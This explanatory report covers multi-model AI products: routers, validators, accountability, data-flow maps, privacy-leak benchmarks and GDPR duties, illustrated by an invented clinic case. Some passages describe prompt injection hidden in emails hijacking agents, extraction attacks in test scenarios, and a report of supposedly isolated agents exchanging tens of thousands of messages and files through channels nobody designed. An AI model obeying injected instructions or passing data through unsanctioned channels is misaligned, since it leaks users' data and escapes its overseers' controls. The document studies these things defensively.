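# Communication and accountability in AI systems built from several models

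## The parts of a multi-model system and what each one does

A multi-model system is a product in which two or more AI models pass data to one another before a result reaches a user or the outside world. Many services that look like one assistant work this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes how a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Engineers also call such products compound AI systems, or multi-agent systems if the models plan their own steps and use tools.

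Many single models use a similar-sounding mechanism called a "mixture of experts", in which a gate sends each fragment of text to only a few of the model's internal blocks. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies and treated this gating, the choice between whole models and the division of a task among agents as one allocation problem at different scales. That is a fair view for engineering, but the differences matter more for accountability, because the internal blocks belong to one model from one supplier and exchange no messages that a person could read. This report therefore does not count a mixture of experts on its own as a multi-model system.

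### Why products combine models

Research on routing is mostly motivated by cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) explains that a powerful model wastes resources on simple questions, while a small model may fail on complex ones. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports that a small local model solved 78 of 100 school-level maths problems, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. If a router could identify those 78 perfectly and the price ratio were exactly a hundred, the bill would be 78 × 1 + 22 × 100 = 2,278 units, instead of 10,000 for sending every question to the expensive model, a saving of about 77 percent.

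Real routers do worse because they have to estimate difficulty before any answer exists. In a separate test on question answering, the router that Gravara and colleagues trained cut costs by 27 percent compared with sending everything to the larger model, but it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a search step that fetched relevant passages reduced the loss to 2.5 points. The models that answered date from 2024, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but are a poor guide to today's prices. A cascade avoids the need to estimate difficulty in advance by trying the small model first and escalating to a larger one when the first answer scores badly, so it already includes a check.

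Some tasks also go better when several models share them, though this can raise the cost. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead model with several subordinate models outperformed the lead model alone by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test of research questions. The same kind of system used about 15 times as many tokens (the text fragments by which providers meter usage) as an ordinary chat. In Anthropic's analysis of a different test, on web browsing, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. So a good part of the gain may come from using more tokens, and dividing the work may mainly be a way to use them. In Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, however, the researcher Mahmud Omar reports that a single agent facing 80 simultaneous clinical tasks fell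 to 16 percent accuracy while using 65 times more compute than the orchestrated system.

A safety filter that sits outside the main model can enforce a rule whatever the main model produces, and engineers can audit or update the filter without touching that model. Gravara and colleagues list this among the standard reasons for building with separate components. The argument is based on the system's structure, and their experiments did not measure how much harm such a filter prevents.

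Adding models does not automatically improve a system. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent wherever possible, because splitting the work too early adds prompts, records and approval points without necessarily improving the results. Mai and colleagues found error propagation, in which one component's mistake becomes another's input, in 46 percent of the studies on sharing out tasks. They also rated 48 percent of the comparisons they appraised in that literature as being at high risk of bias, so its claims of benefit deserve some caution.

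### One request, followed through a clinic's assistant

The following case is invented, including the drug's effect. In it, a painkiller is safe for most people at its usual dose but harmful to people with kidney disease.

1. A patient writes to a clinic's message assistant and asks whether to take the usual dose of the painkiller.
2. A router classifies the message as a question about medicines and sends it to a medication specialist.
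3. A summariser condenses the patient's record. The record contains a line on kidney disease, and the summary leaves it out.
4. The medication specialist receives the question and the summary, and recommends the usual dose.
5. A validator receives the question, the summary and the answer, but not the record. It approves the answer.
6. The assistant sends the answer. The patient takes the dose and suffers harm.

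The clinic bought the assembled system from one company. The models inside it come from two others.

The router selects which model handles a request. It can be a model itself or a few rules, and here it correctly sent a question about a painkiller to the medication specialist. A specialist is a model that handles one part of the work. The summariser is a specialist, like the medication model, even though its output never reaches the patient.

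The orchestrator is the program or model that splits a task, hands out the parts and collects the results. In the clinic's system it is ordinary code that calls the summariser, waits for the summary, gives it to the medication specialist and passes the result to the validator. In Anthropic's research product it is the lead model, which writes instructions for the others. Early versions of those instructions were so vague that several subordinate models ran the same searches. One component can handle both routing and orchestration, or two components can split them. *xRouter* (2025) presents a system in which a small language model chooses which models to call, or answers the question itself, and a separate engine makes the calls, retries any that fail, validates the responses and keeps the log.

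A validator checks another model's input, output or proposed action, and can pass it, block it or escalate it, for instance to a nurse. "Validator" here covers two roles that Gravara and colleagues distinguish: a verifier, which tests an answer against acceptance criteria and sends it back for another attempt if it fails, and a guardrail, which filters inputs and outputs for safety or compliance.

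A handoff is the message, with any attached data, that one model passes to the next. In the clinic's run, the router sends the question to the medication specialist, the summariser sends the specialist the summary, and the validator receives the question, summary and answer together. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for when a specialist takes control of the conversation and is responsible for the next reply. When a manager calls a specialist for help but remains responsible for the reply, OpenAI calls the arrangement "agents as tools". The distinction matters when reading product documentation, but in both arrangements one model passes a message to another, and that message can leave something out.

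A trace is the stored record of every step of one run, including the inputs, the outputs and the model that served each step. When users reported that Anthropic's research product missed obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of source or a failed tool until they used full tracing. In the clinic's case, a trace that kept both the record and the summary would let an investigator compare them and notice the missing line. A trace that kept only the final question and answer would not reveal the omission, because both would look sensible.

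The assembling company sells more than the models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a study published in 2026, counts prompt templates, routing policies and sampling settings among the components that orchestration adds. These components include the instruction on what the summariser should keep and the setting that withheld the full record from the validator. Either could be at fault in the clinic's case even if the suppliers delivered every model without defects.

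Real products have a similar structure. Amazon describes its Health AI assistant as a core agent that talks with patients, sub-agents for particular workflows, "auditor" agents that review conversations in real time and "sentinel" agents that monitor the system, with ways to escalate to human clinicians. Amazon extended it beyond members of its One Medical clinics in March 2026, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Amazon also says that Health AI directs customers to a human provider when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. That rule helps only if some part of the system detects the uncertainty, and a summary with a line missing can look exactly like a healthier patient's summary. Verily (2026) addresses this problem more directly by having its assistant, Violet, first review the medical history for conditions that need specialised care, such as pregnancy or a transplant. Both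 accounts are the companies' own descriptions of their designs and don't show how often the designs work.

The clinic's case raises three questions that apply to any product built this way. What new data flows arise when several models handle one request? Do validators add real protection, or mostly the appearance of it? Who is accountable for the result when one model's misleading output causes another to make a mistake? The second and third questions require more precise terms to discuss usefully.

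### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A validator's miss rate is the share of bad outputs or actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good ones it stops.

Suppose a pharmacist reviews a month of the clinic's answers, using the full patient records, and judges 20 of them unsafe and 400 safe. The validator had passed 3 of the 20 unsafe answers, a miss rate of 15 percent. It had stopped 12 of the 400 safe answers, a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

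The two rates have different denominators, which can mislead people. The validator stopped 29 answers, 17 unsafe and 12 safe, so about two in five of the answers sent to a nurse were safe, even though the false alarm rate was only 3 percent. Both rates are needed to judge a validator, because it could avoid every false alarm by approving everything or catch every unsafe answer by blocking everything.

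The measured miss rate also depends on whether the pharmacist compares the answers with the summary or with the record. The painkiller answer looks good against the summary, so the validator's approval counts as correct, but checking the record shows that the answer is bad and the approval is a miss. A company that checked answers only against summaries could report an excellent miss rate while patients came to harm in cases it had counted as successes. Nor can one validator's rates be used to tell whether a second validator would miss the same answers, a problem known as correlated failure.

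### Four questions inside the word "responsible"

If someone at the clinic asks which part of the system was responsible for the harm, the question is ambiguous because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain in which the word changes its meaning as the story goes on. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the senses he separated as role, cause, liability and capacity. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted the scheme to AI, taking capacity for granted in people and adding moral responsibility. For a multi-model system, four practical questions need separate answers.

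Porter and colleagues count something as causally responsible for an outcome if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The summariser's omission of the kidney line plausibly passes, since the specialist would probably have answered differently if the summary had included it. The validator's approval also passes, because a block would have kept the answer from the patient. Calling a component causally responsible in this sense makes no judgement about fault.

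**Which component failed its specification?** This question concerns the task an engineer assigned, which Porter and colleagues class under role-responsibility. The answer depends on each component's instructions, which can't be inferred from the outcome. If the summariser was told to include every diagnosis, it failed. If it was told to include the five most recent entries and the kidney line was the sixth, it met its specification. A validator whose task was to check the answer against the summary also met its specification, even though it let a harmful answer through. The patient can be harmed even when every component meets its specification, in which case the fault lies in how somebody divided the work. Porter and colleagues propose that anyone assigning a task should ask whether the component can realistically perform it with the support available. A validator without the record could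 not realistically have caught this error.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The question of who must explain is therefore incomplete until someone names the forum. The clinic might have to explain itself to the patient, and the company that assembled the system might have to explain itself to the clinic, and the two explanations could be about quite different things. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises a similar view in the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, that responsibility is a relation and one should ask to whom an actor is responsible as well as for what. The obligation to explain stays with a person or an organisation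 even when a model generates text that reads like an explanation.

**Who must pay?** Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. It too can fall only on people and organisations, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is not enough for liability. In negligence, for example, the claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the harm fell within the scope of that duty. Porter and colleagues also list causal responsibility as a necessary condition, but their own discussion of vicarious liability shows an exception, since an employer may have to compensate for a wrong that an employee committed. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their framework for safety-critical systems, says explicitly that someone can bear responsibility vicariously without having contributed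 causally at all. A complete list of the causes in the clinic's case would therefore not settle which of the companies, if any, owes the patient money.

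## Mapping where information travels between the models

A data-flow map shows the paths along which a system's components pass data to one another, what data each path carries, and what the receiving component needs. Privacy reviewers use such maps to find data sent to components that don't need it. In the clinic's case, comparing what was sent with what was needed would also show that the line on kidney disease never reached the component that needed it.

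A reviewer can draw the map in four steps:

1. List the components, including databases, tools and log stores as well as models, and note which company runs each one.
2. List every channel through which one component can pass data to another.
3. For each data field and each recipient, mark whether the recipient needs the field for its task.
4. Run the system on realistic cases, record what each channel carried, and compare the record with the marks.

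Marking which model needs which information takes the most judgement. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, used two experts per domain, such as healthcare compliance officers. A data field counted as needed only if both experts rated it at least "probably required". That rule suits a privacy test because it leaves out anything disputed. It is riskier for a clinic, because if only one of two doctors thinks the medication specialist needs the kidney diagnosis, wrongly leaving it out is more dangerous than sharing it unnecessarily.

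### Seven channels and a definition of a leak

AgentLeak distinguishes seven channels. The final output is what the user receives. Messages between agents carry delegated tasks and their results. Tool inputs are the arguments a model sends to another program, such as a patient number for a record lookup, and tool outputs are the results the program returns. Shared memory holds data that several components can read, sometimes long after the run that stored it. Logs record the system's activity, often including a model's written reasoning. Stored artifacts are the files and records that a run leaves behind. El Yagoubi and colleagues classify shared memory and messages between agents as internal. The other five channels cross the system's boundary, where existing filters can inspect them.

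Their definition of a leak starts from a "vault" V, the set of sensitive fields in a case, and an allowed set A, the fields in V that the task requires. With C₁ to C₇ as the channels, a leak occurs when

$$\exists\, v_i \in V \setminus A,\ \exists\, C_j:\ \mathrm{sim}(v_i, \mathrm{content}(C_j)) > \tau$$

The definition is met when at least one channel contains a field from outside the allowed set, in a form whose similarity to the original exceeds a threshold τ. It uses similarity because models paraphrase. For example, a message that mentions treatment for diabetes discloses the diagnosis without repeating its code.

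The formula does not cover who receives the field, or cases where a needed field fails to arrive. Both matter for the clinic, and a map can record both. Suppose the clinic's summariser fetches the record through a tool and includes the patient's insurance number in its summary, although no later component needs the number.

| Path | Channel | Recipient needs | Recipient got | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
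| Record store to summariser | Tool output | Age, diagnoses, medicines, allergies | Whole record | Insurance number, home address | Nothing |
| Summariser to medication specialist | Message between agents | The same medical facts | Summary | Insurance number | Kidney disease |
| Orchestrator to validator | Message between agents | Question, answer, the same medical facts | Question, answer, summary | Insurance number | Kidney disease |
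| All components to log store | Logs | Enough to reconstruct the run | Full text of every step | Depends on who can read the log | Nothing |
| Assistant to patient | Final output | Advice that fits the patient's health | "Take the usual dose" | Nothing | Warning about kidney disease |

Someone who audited only the final output would find no leak, even though the insurance number went to three models that did not need it. There is no simple answer for the log row, because an investigator may later need the full text that a privacy reviewer would like to delete.

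### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario had 29 sensitive fields, three of which the task required. Half the scenarios included attempts to extract data, and the other half involved no attack. They tested five models, all since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Each of the 4,979 valid traces paired two runs of the same task, one by a single agent and the other by a coordinator agent and a worker agent.

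The final output leaked in 27.2 percent of the two-agent runs, against 43.2 percent of the single-agent runs. Splitting the work seemed to improve privacy when judged by outputs alone, although El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the more structured prompts in the two-agent runs may account for part of the difference. But the two-agent system leaked much more often internally, with leaks in messages between the agents in 68.8 percent of runs and in shared memory in 46.7 percent. At least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9 percent of runs.

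In 2,076 traces, or 41.7 percent, the final output was clean while an internal channel leaked. That percentage is a share of all traces, including those without any violation, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of violations that output-only audits miss. An output-only audit would have missed about 60 percent of the traces that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9). Healthcare had the widest gap, with a clean output and an internal leak in 62.4 percent of its traces.

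The finding that messages between agents leak more often than final outputs is more reliable than any particular leak rate. It held for all five models, but the rate for messages ranged from 28.1 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 percent with Mistral Large. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks (software kits for connecting agents), with no attacks, the rate was only 28 to 35 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main dataset, but their own breakdown contradicts this: messages leaked in 69.3 percent of the main traces that had no attack. Something else about the two tests must differ, so a company can't use either test to estimate its own leak rate.

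The measured leak rates also depend on the detector. Simple pattern matching found few of the leaks, so the study relied mostly on a language model as judge. On a labelled test set, the judge had a miss rate of 7.4 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.8 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but its false alarms raise the measured rates.

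In a separate set of scenarios, a sanitiser applied only to the final output cut leaks there from 48 percent to 1 percent but left internal leaks at 31 percent. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that applied the same kind of redaction to messages and shared memory. Over 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5 percent to 2.4 percent, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6 percent to 73.9 percent. In most of the tasks that were no longer completed, the agents had a legitimate need to share data.

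### Should internal sharing count as a leak?

One objection is that not all of this should be called leakage. If two models run on one company's servers under the same access controls, and no person sees the message between them, it is hard to say who the information has leaked to. Similarly, a hospital doctor who gives a colleague the whole chart instead of one page has not usually caused a breach.

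El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate the objection by distinguishing policy violations from increased risk of exposure and from actual breaches. A policy violation occurs when an agent shares more than the task requires, and a breach occurs when data reach someone who isn't authorized to see them. Their benchmark measures policy violations. They argue that these matter because each unnecessary copy of the data could be exposed by a compromised agent, a careless log setting or an overlong storage period.

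That argument supports counting over-sharing, but it doesn't support treating 68.8 percent as a breach rate. How much each case of over-sharing matters depends on facts that the map should record, such as who runs the recipient, how long it keeps the data and who can read the data. The added risk is small if the clinic's insurance number passes between two models on one server and is deleted after the run, but larger if the number ends up in another company's permanent logs.

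The strict test also raises the count. A summary of definitions in the paper treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. This is stricter than the formula, since it would rule out sharing even the fields a worker needs. In 50 scenarios, settings that blocked all sharing of sensitive data between agents reduced task success to between 35 and 65 percent. The clinic's case is worse than a failed task, because a component that lacked a sensitive fact still gave confident advice.

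### How the layout changes who receives the data

AgentLeak's definition is based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the context, including who receives it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) includes the recipient in the definition. For example, a kidney diagnosis may properly be shared with the medication specialist, but sharing it with a scheduling agent may still be a violation.

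They ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in each of six layouts: the original pair of agents, a star with one coordinator and six workers, fully connected groups of four, seven and ten, and a seven-agent hierarchy. The main tests used one open model, Qwen3-32B. Surface leakage, the share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure in any channel, stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent. Disclosure to agents that existed only because of the layout rose from 0 percent in the pair to about 35 percent in the star, 44 to 46 percent in the connected groups and 50 percent in the hierarchy. The highest figure was 52.2 percent, when the test included an attacker inside the system.

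The rise from zero is partly a result of the experiment's design. The original pair had no added agents, so its figure had to be zero, and the study gave the added agents no authority to receive the protected data. The experiment does show that routine coordination carried the data to those agents in a third to a half of cases. The number of agents was a poor predictor of the result, since ten connected agents did no worse than four.

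A broader measure, disclosure to any unauthorised recipient, was already 84.3 percent in the original pair and never exceeded 86.0 percent. Surface leakage should by definition include every such disclosure, but it was only about 61 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the two measures have different denominators. Both measures still suggest that the layout mainly changed who received the data and had little effect on whether any unauthorised recipient did.

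Software and models mattered more than layout. With the same scenarios and model, leak rates ranged from 0.29 percent in Google's agent framework to 43.38 percent in Microsoft's AutoGen. Among four models in the same richer layouts, disclosure to added agents ranged from about 9 percent with Gemini-3.7-Flash to about 66 percent with GPT-5-mini. Despite its low average, Gemini forwarded criminal histories in 63.6 percent of cases, though it almost never forwarded structured identifiers such as phone numbers.

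Traces from the hierarchy suggest one reason frameworks differ. In AutoGen, agents pass data along by retelling it in messages. When an added agent was within one step of the source, it received the protected value in 34.0 percent of runs, but when every added agent was at least two steps away, the rate was 2.8 percent. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, and distance gave no protection there (55.9 percent within one step, 60.3 percent farther away). Ogundoyin and Ikram present this explanation as consistent with their traces and leave other causes open. An architecture diagram is therefore not enough to map where data travels, because two products with the same diagram can send data to quite different places.

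Disclosure also varied with the kind of message. When one agent asked another to confirm or deny a specific value, the reply disclosed protected data in 25.9 percent of turns, compared with at most 2.7 percent for any other kind of exchange. Adding a checking step to a system is likely to generate questions of this type.

### A filter that checks the recipient

A filter that deletes every sensitive value would remove the kidney diagnosis on its way to the medication specialist, along with the insurance number. Ogundoyin and Ikram designed a filter called RECONS to tell the two apart. It inspects each event before the data reach the next component and works in three steps:

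1. **Detect.** Pattern rules find values such as account numbers and dates. A recogniser of names and other entities covers values without a fixed pattern, and a language model looks for sensitive facts in ordinary prose, such as a health condition that somebody mentions in passing.
2. **Decide.** The filter looks up whether this recipient may have this value. If so, the value passes unchanged. Only messages between agents and reads from shared memory name a recipient, so on the other channels the filter falls back on a fixed list of permitted fields.
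3. **Transform.** If the recipient lacks authority, the filter replaces the value. An account number becomes an encrypted string of the same format, a name becomes a consistent pseudonym, and a sentence gets a vaguer rewording. If no replacement works, the filter deletes the value.

In 405 held-out test scenarios, unauthorised recipients could still read 29.25 percent of the values that the RECONS filter should have hidden, down from 96.7 percent without a filter. Deleting every detected value lowered this to 28.3 percent but preserved only 20.5 percent of authorised disclosures, compared with 94.1 percent for RECONS.

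The evidence for that comparison is thin. The test contained only 303 authorised disclosures, and the difference between the methods came from 10 scenarios. The results also list 0 percent of authorised disclosures preserved with no filter, which is odd because a system that removes nothing should preserve everything. A simpler version of RECONS, which used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient, preserved all 303 while leaving 29.81 percent of the forbidden values readable. On this data, then, most of the advantage over blanket deletion came from having a list of permitted fields. Checking the recipient reduced leakage by a further 0.56 percentage points but also removed about 18 authorised disclosures. It might help more in a system where many fields are appropriate for one model but not another, as in a clinic, but this test contained few such cases.

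Missed detections account for 9,657 of the 10,116 values that still got through (95.5 percent). Only values that the detector flags reach the decision step, so better rules about recipients cannot help with the ones it misses. Detection was weakest for values whose sensitivity lies in their meaning, such as diagnoses and internal notes. Of these contextual values that needed hiding, 55.7 percent remained readable, compared with 17.6 percent of names and addresses. An early version of the detector was also less reliable on structured data. It found 85 percent of identifiers and similar values in messages between agents but only 39 percent in tool inputs. The weakness with contextual values is a problem for clinics, because much of what they need to protect is diagnoses in free text.

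### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data at the source and carries them through every later step. Anything a model produces after reading a medical record inherits the record's label, so the system does not have to recognise a diagnosis in a paraphrase.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people or components allowed to read it, and an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. When a model combines two pieces, the result may go only to readers permitted for both, and it is untrusted if either piece was. Suppose that the medication specialist and the clinic's nurses may read the patient's diagnoses, while the nurses and a billing model may read the insurance details. Then only the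 nurses may read a summary drawn from both:

{medication specialist, nurses} ∩ {billing model, nurses} = {nurses}

The system would block the handoff to the medication specialist even if the summary happened to contain no insurance details. FIDES cannot tell which input shaped which part of a model's text, so it assumes that all of them did. To keep this caution from stopping all work, it proceeds as follows:

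1. A wrapper around each tool attaches labels to whatever the tool returns.
2. If a result would make the planning model's context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable on unread, or put a question about it to a separate model that has no access to tools. If the design limits that model's answer to yes or no, at most one bit of the hidden data comes back.
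4. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call and stops any call that breaks the policy.

Code makes the final check, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the labels are correct, confidential data do not flow directly to a place the policy forbids. The proof doesn't cover indirect inference. If the clinic's assistant books a kidney scan after reading a record, anyone who can see the booking learns something about the patient, even though no text from the record has moved. Costa and colleagues considered ruling out such inferences too, but judged that doing so would forbid too many useful actions.

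Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model will read, such as an email. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without label checks. None succeeded with FIDES's checks, although the benchmark's automatic scorer counted three successes that Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them. The results show that the checks can stop hijacked actions, but they are weaker evidence about the over-sharing that AgentLeak measured, in which an agent passes on too much without being attacked.

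The protection reduced the number of tasks completed. The ordinary agent completed 98.8 percent of banking tasks without checks and 37.5 percent with them, while FIDES completed 52.5 percent with checks. Many of the failures were by design, because the policy forbids tasks such as "read this file and follow its instructions" when the file is untrusted. Others occurred because the model confused its variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, success on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. Models newer than these two would probably fail less often, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

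Labels also tend to accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop distinguishing anything. This is likely to happen in a long-running assistant with shared memory. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that existing methods slow systems down substantially, which matters for a patient waiting for a reply. How the designer arranges the agents also affects how much usefulness the system loses. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), some features of the arrangement correlated very closely with this loss (up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and denser systems lost less.

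Other designs relax different restrictions. FIDES gives no tools to the model that reads hidden data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets such a subordinate agent use tools but restricts which ones it may call after it has read untrusted data. The subordinate agent's output stays labelled when it is returned to the main agent.

For the clinic, a filter and labels differ largely in the kinds of error they allow. A filter lets the task continue, but it passes whatever its detector misses without warning anyone. Labels catch paraphrases that a detector would miss, but somebody has to label every source correctly and write rules for releasing data when a restriction is too cautious. Neither would have restored the kidney line, because both only limit what information travels between the models.

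### When a second company's model receives the data

If the medication specialist runs on its supplier's servers, each question sends a patient's health data to another company, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the transfer. If the assembling company ran a copy of the model on its own machines, the supplier would receive none of that data. The map therefore needs to show who runs each model, which may not be the company that trained it.

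The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The insurance number is not necessary, since a model can give advice on a painkiller without it. The principle applies to any processing, even within one company. Article 25 also requires organisations to build such limits into their systems and, by default, to process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. A map that lists which fields each recipient needs is a natural way to show compliance.

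Minimisation also requires that the data sent be "adequate" for its purpose, though people usually cite it as a reason to send less. A summary without the kidney diagnosis is inadequate for advice on that painkiller, so a clinic that withheld diagnoses from the medication specialist to protect privacy would be misreading the principle.

Contracts are a separate requirement. The GDPR calls the organisation that decides why and how to process data the controller, and a company that processes them on its behalf a processor. Here the clinic would normally be the controller, the assembling company its processor, and the model's supplier a further processor, often called a sub-processor. Article 28 requires a binding contract between controller and processor that sets out the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, and the types of data and people concerned. Under that contract,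 the processor must:

- act only on the clinic's documented instructions and keep the data confidential and secure
- help the clinic answer patients who exercise their rights, for instance to see or correct their data
- delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep them
- give the clinic the information it needs to verify compliance, and allow audits.

The assembling company needs the clinic's written authorisation to bring in the model's supplier. The clinic can authorise suppliers in general, but the company must then announce any change so that the clinic can object. The company must also bind the supplier to the same data protection obligations, and it remains fully liable to the clinic if the supplier fails to meet them. Switching freely between suppliers' models can therefore cause a contractual problem even if every model performs well.

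If the supplier uses patients' messages for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it is a controller for that use under the GDPR and needs its own legal basis. Processing health data also requires one of the grounds in Article 9, and further rules apply to sending the data outside the European Economic Area. A valid contract does not by itself satisfy these requirements or make it lawful to send the insurance number.

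It is less settled how the law will classify messages between two models inside one product, which El Yagoubi and colleagues describe as an open question for regulators. The question is easiest to answer when a message passes from one company to another, because the roles of controller and processor already fit that case.

### Channels that nobody designed

A map drawn from design documents shows only the intended paths. Components can also exchange data through a shared cache, a temporary file, an error report or a memory store that nobody cleared between patients. Agents that plan their own steps may use such paths deliberately. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and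 files.

A reviewer can use a marker to look for accidental paths. The clinic could create a fictitious patient, put a unique code in the record and run a few questions through the assistant. The reviewer would then search every cache, log, memory store and outgoing connection for the code, especially in places where it should not be according to the map. AgentLeak used such markers as one layer of its detector, but they accounted for only 8 percent of the leaks it detected because models usually paraphrase. Finding a marker therefore proves that a path exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is no path, and the number of markers found is a poor measure of how much data escapes.

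An observer might also infer a withheld value from scattered hints, which a map would miss. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested whether such a value could be reconstructed from channels or agents that had not disclosed it. Of 179,098 cases and combinations, their automated judge flagged 550, and a manual audit rejected all of them. In those runs, data escaped through direct disclosure and forwarding, which a map can record. However, the test covered only the seven known channels and assumed that observers did not pool what they saw across separate runs.

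Restricting access works better than searching for paths one at a time. If the operating environment blocks every connection and storage location except those on the map, an attempt to use a forgotten path fails visibly instead of transferring information unnoticed. The clinic would have to repeat the marker test after each change of framework or supplier, since either can open a path missing from the old map.

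## Choosing which model answers, and recording the choice

The clinic's data-flow map has a row for the medication specialist, but the model behind that name can change from one message to the next. Many systems choose a model for each request, to save money or for safety, and sometimes the model's supplier makes the choice. If the clinic records only the model it asked for, an investigator may later examine the wrong one.

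### Predicting the right model in advance

A predictive router picks a model from the request alone, before any model has answered:

1. Before launch, the builder runs the candidate models on a set of old requests and grades the answers.
2. From those grades, the router learns to estimate how well each model would do on a new request.
3. When a request arrives, the router picks the model with the highest estimated quality after a deduction for cost.

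Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, write the last step as

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_{m}\,[\,y_m(x) - \lambda c_m(x)\,]$$

where y is the quality of model m on request x, c is its cost, and λ is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose a cheap model costs 1, a strong model costs 10, and λ is 0.01. If the router expects the cheap model to be right 90 percent of the time on an easy question and the strong one 95 percent, their scores are 0.89 and 0.85, and the cheap model gets the question. On a harder question, with expectations of 50 and 80 percent, the scores are 0.49 and 0.70, and the strong model gets it.

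RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, is an early and influential router of this kind. According to Moslem and Kelleher, it chooses between one strong and one weak model by estimating the probability that the strong model's answer would win a comparison. Ong and colleagues trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and improved it substantially by adding comparisons judged by a language model. Votes record which answer people liked, so they are a doubtful guide for a clinic, where a patient may well prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

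A system's existing logs are convenient training data for a new router, but each logged question has an answer only from the model that the system chose at the time. If the old router sent the small model only easy questions, the small model will look better than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that corrects for this statistically.

The alternative is to run every candidate on every training question, which can be expensive. Lai and colleagues calculate the break-even point by dividing this initial cost by the saving per request. Running both of the example's models on 5,000 old questions would cost 5,000 × 11 = 55,000 units, excluding the cost of grading the answers. A router that then saved 6 units per question would need about 9,200 questions to recover that cost, which could take a small clinic a long time. The method Lai and colleagues propose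 collects only 33 to 41 percent of the available grades. In their tests, it needed roughly 2 to 10 times fewer requests to break even than the fastest conventional router, at competitive quality.

### Trying the cheap model first

In a cascade, a scorer decides whether to return the cheap model's answer or pass the request to a stronger model. FrugalGPT, by Chen and colleagues, is the usual reference for this design. It learns the order in which to try the models and the scorers that decide when to stop. In AutoMix, a later system, the small model checks its own answer.

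The scorer is a kind of validator, so it has a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 and errs on 20 percent of requests, while the strong one costs 10 and errs on 8 percent. The scorer catches 75 percent of the cheap model's errors but also escalates 18.75 percent of its right answers. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Cheap model right | Cheap model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
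| Sent to the user | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Escalated | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The cheap model answers all 1,000 requests and the strong model answers 300, so the mean cost is (1,000 × 1 + 300 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 4, ignoring the scorer's own cost. If the strong model's 8 percent error rate also holds for the 300 escalated requests, it would get 24 of them wrong. Adding the 50 wrong answers that got past the scorer gives 74 errors, or 7.4 percent, which would make the cascade more accurate than the strong model alone at 40 percent of the price.

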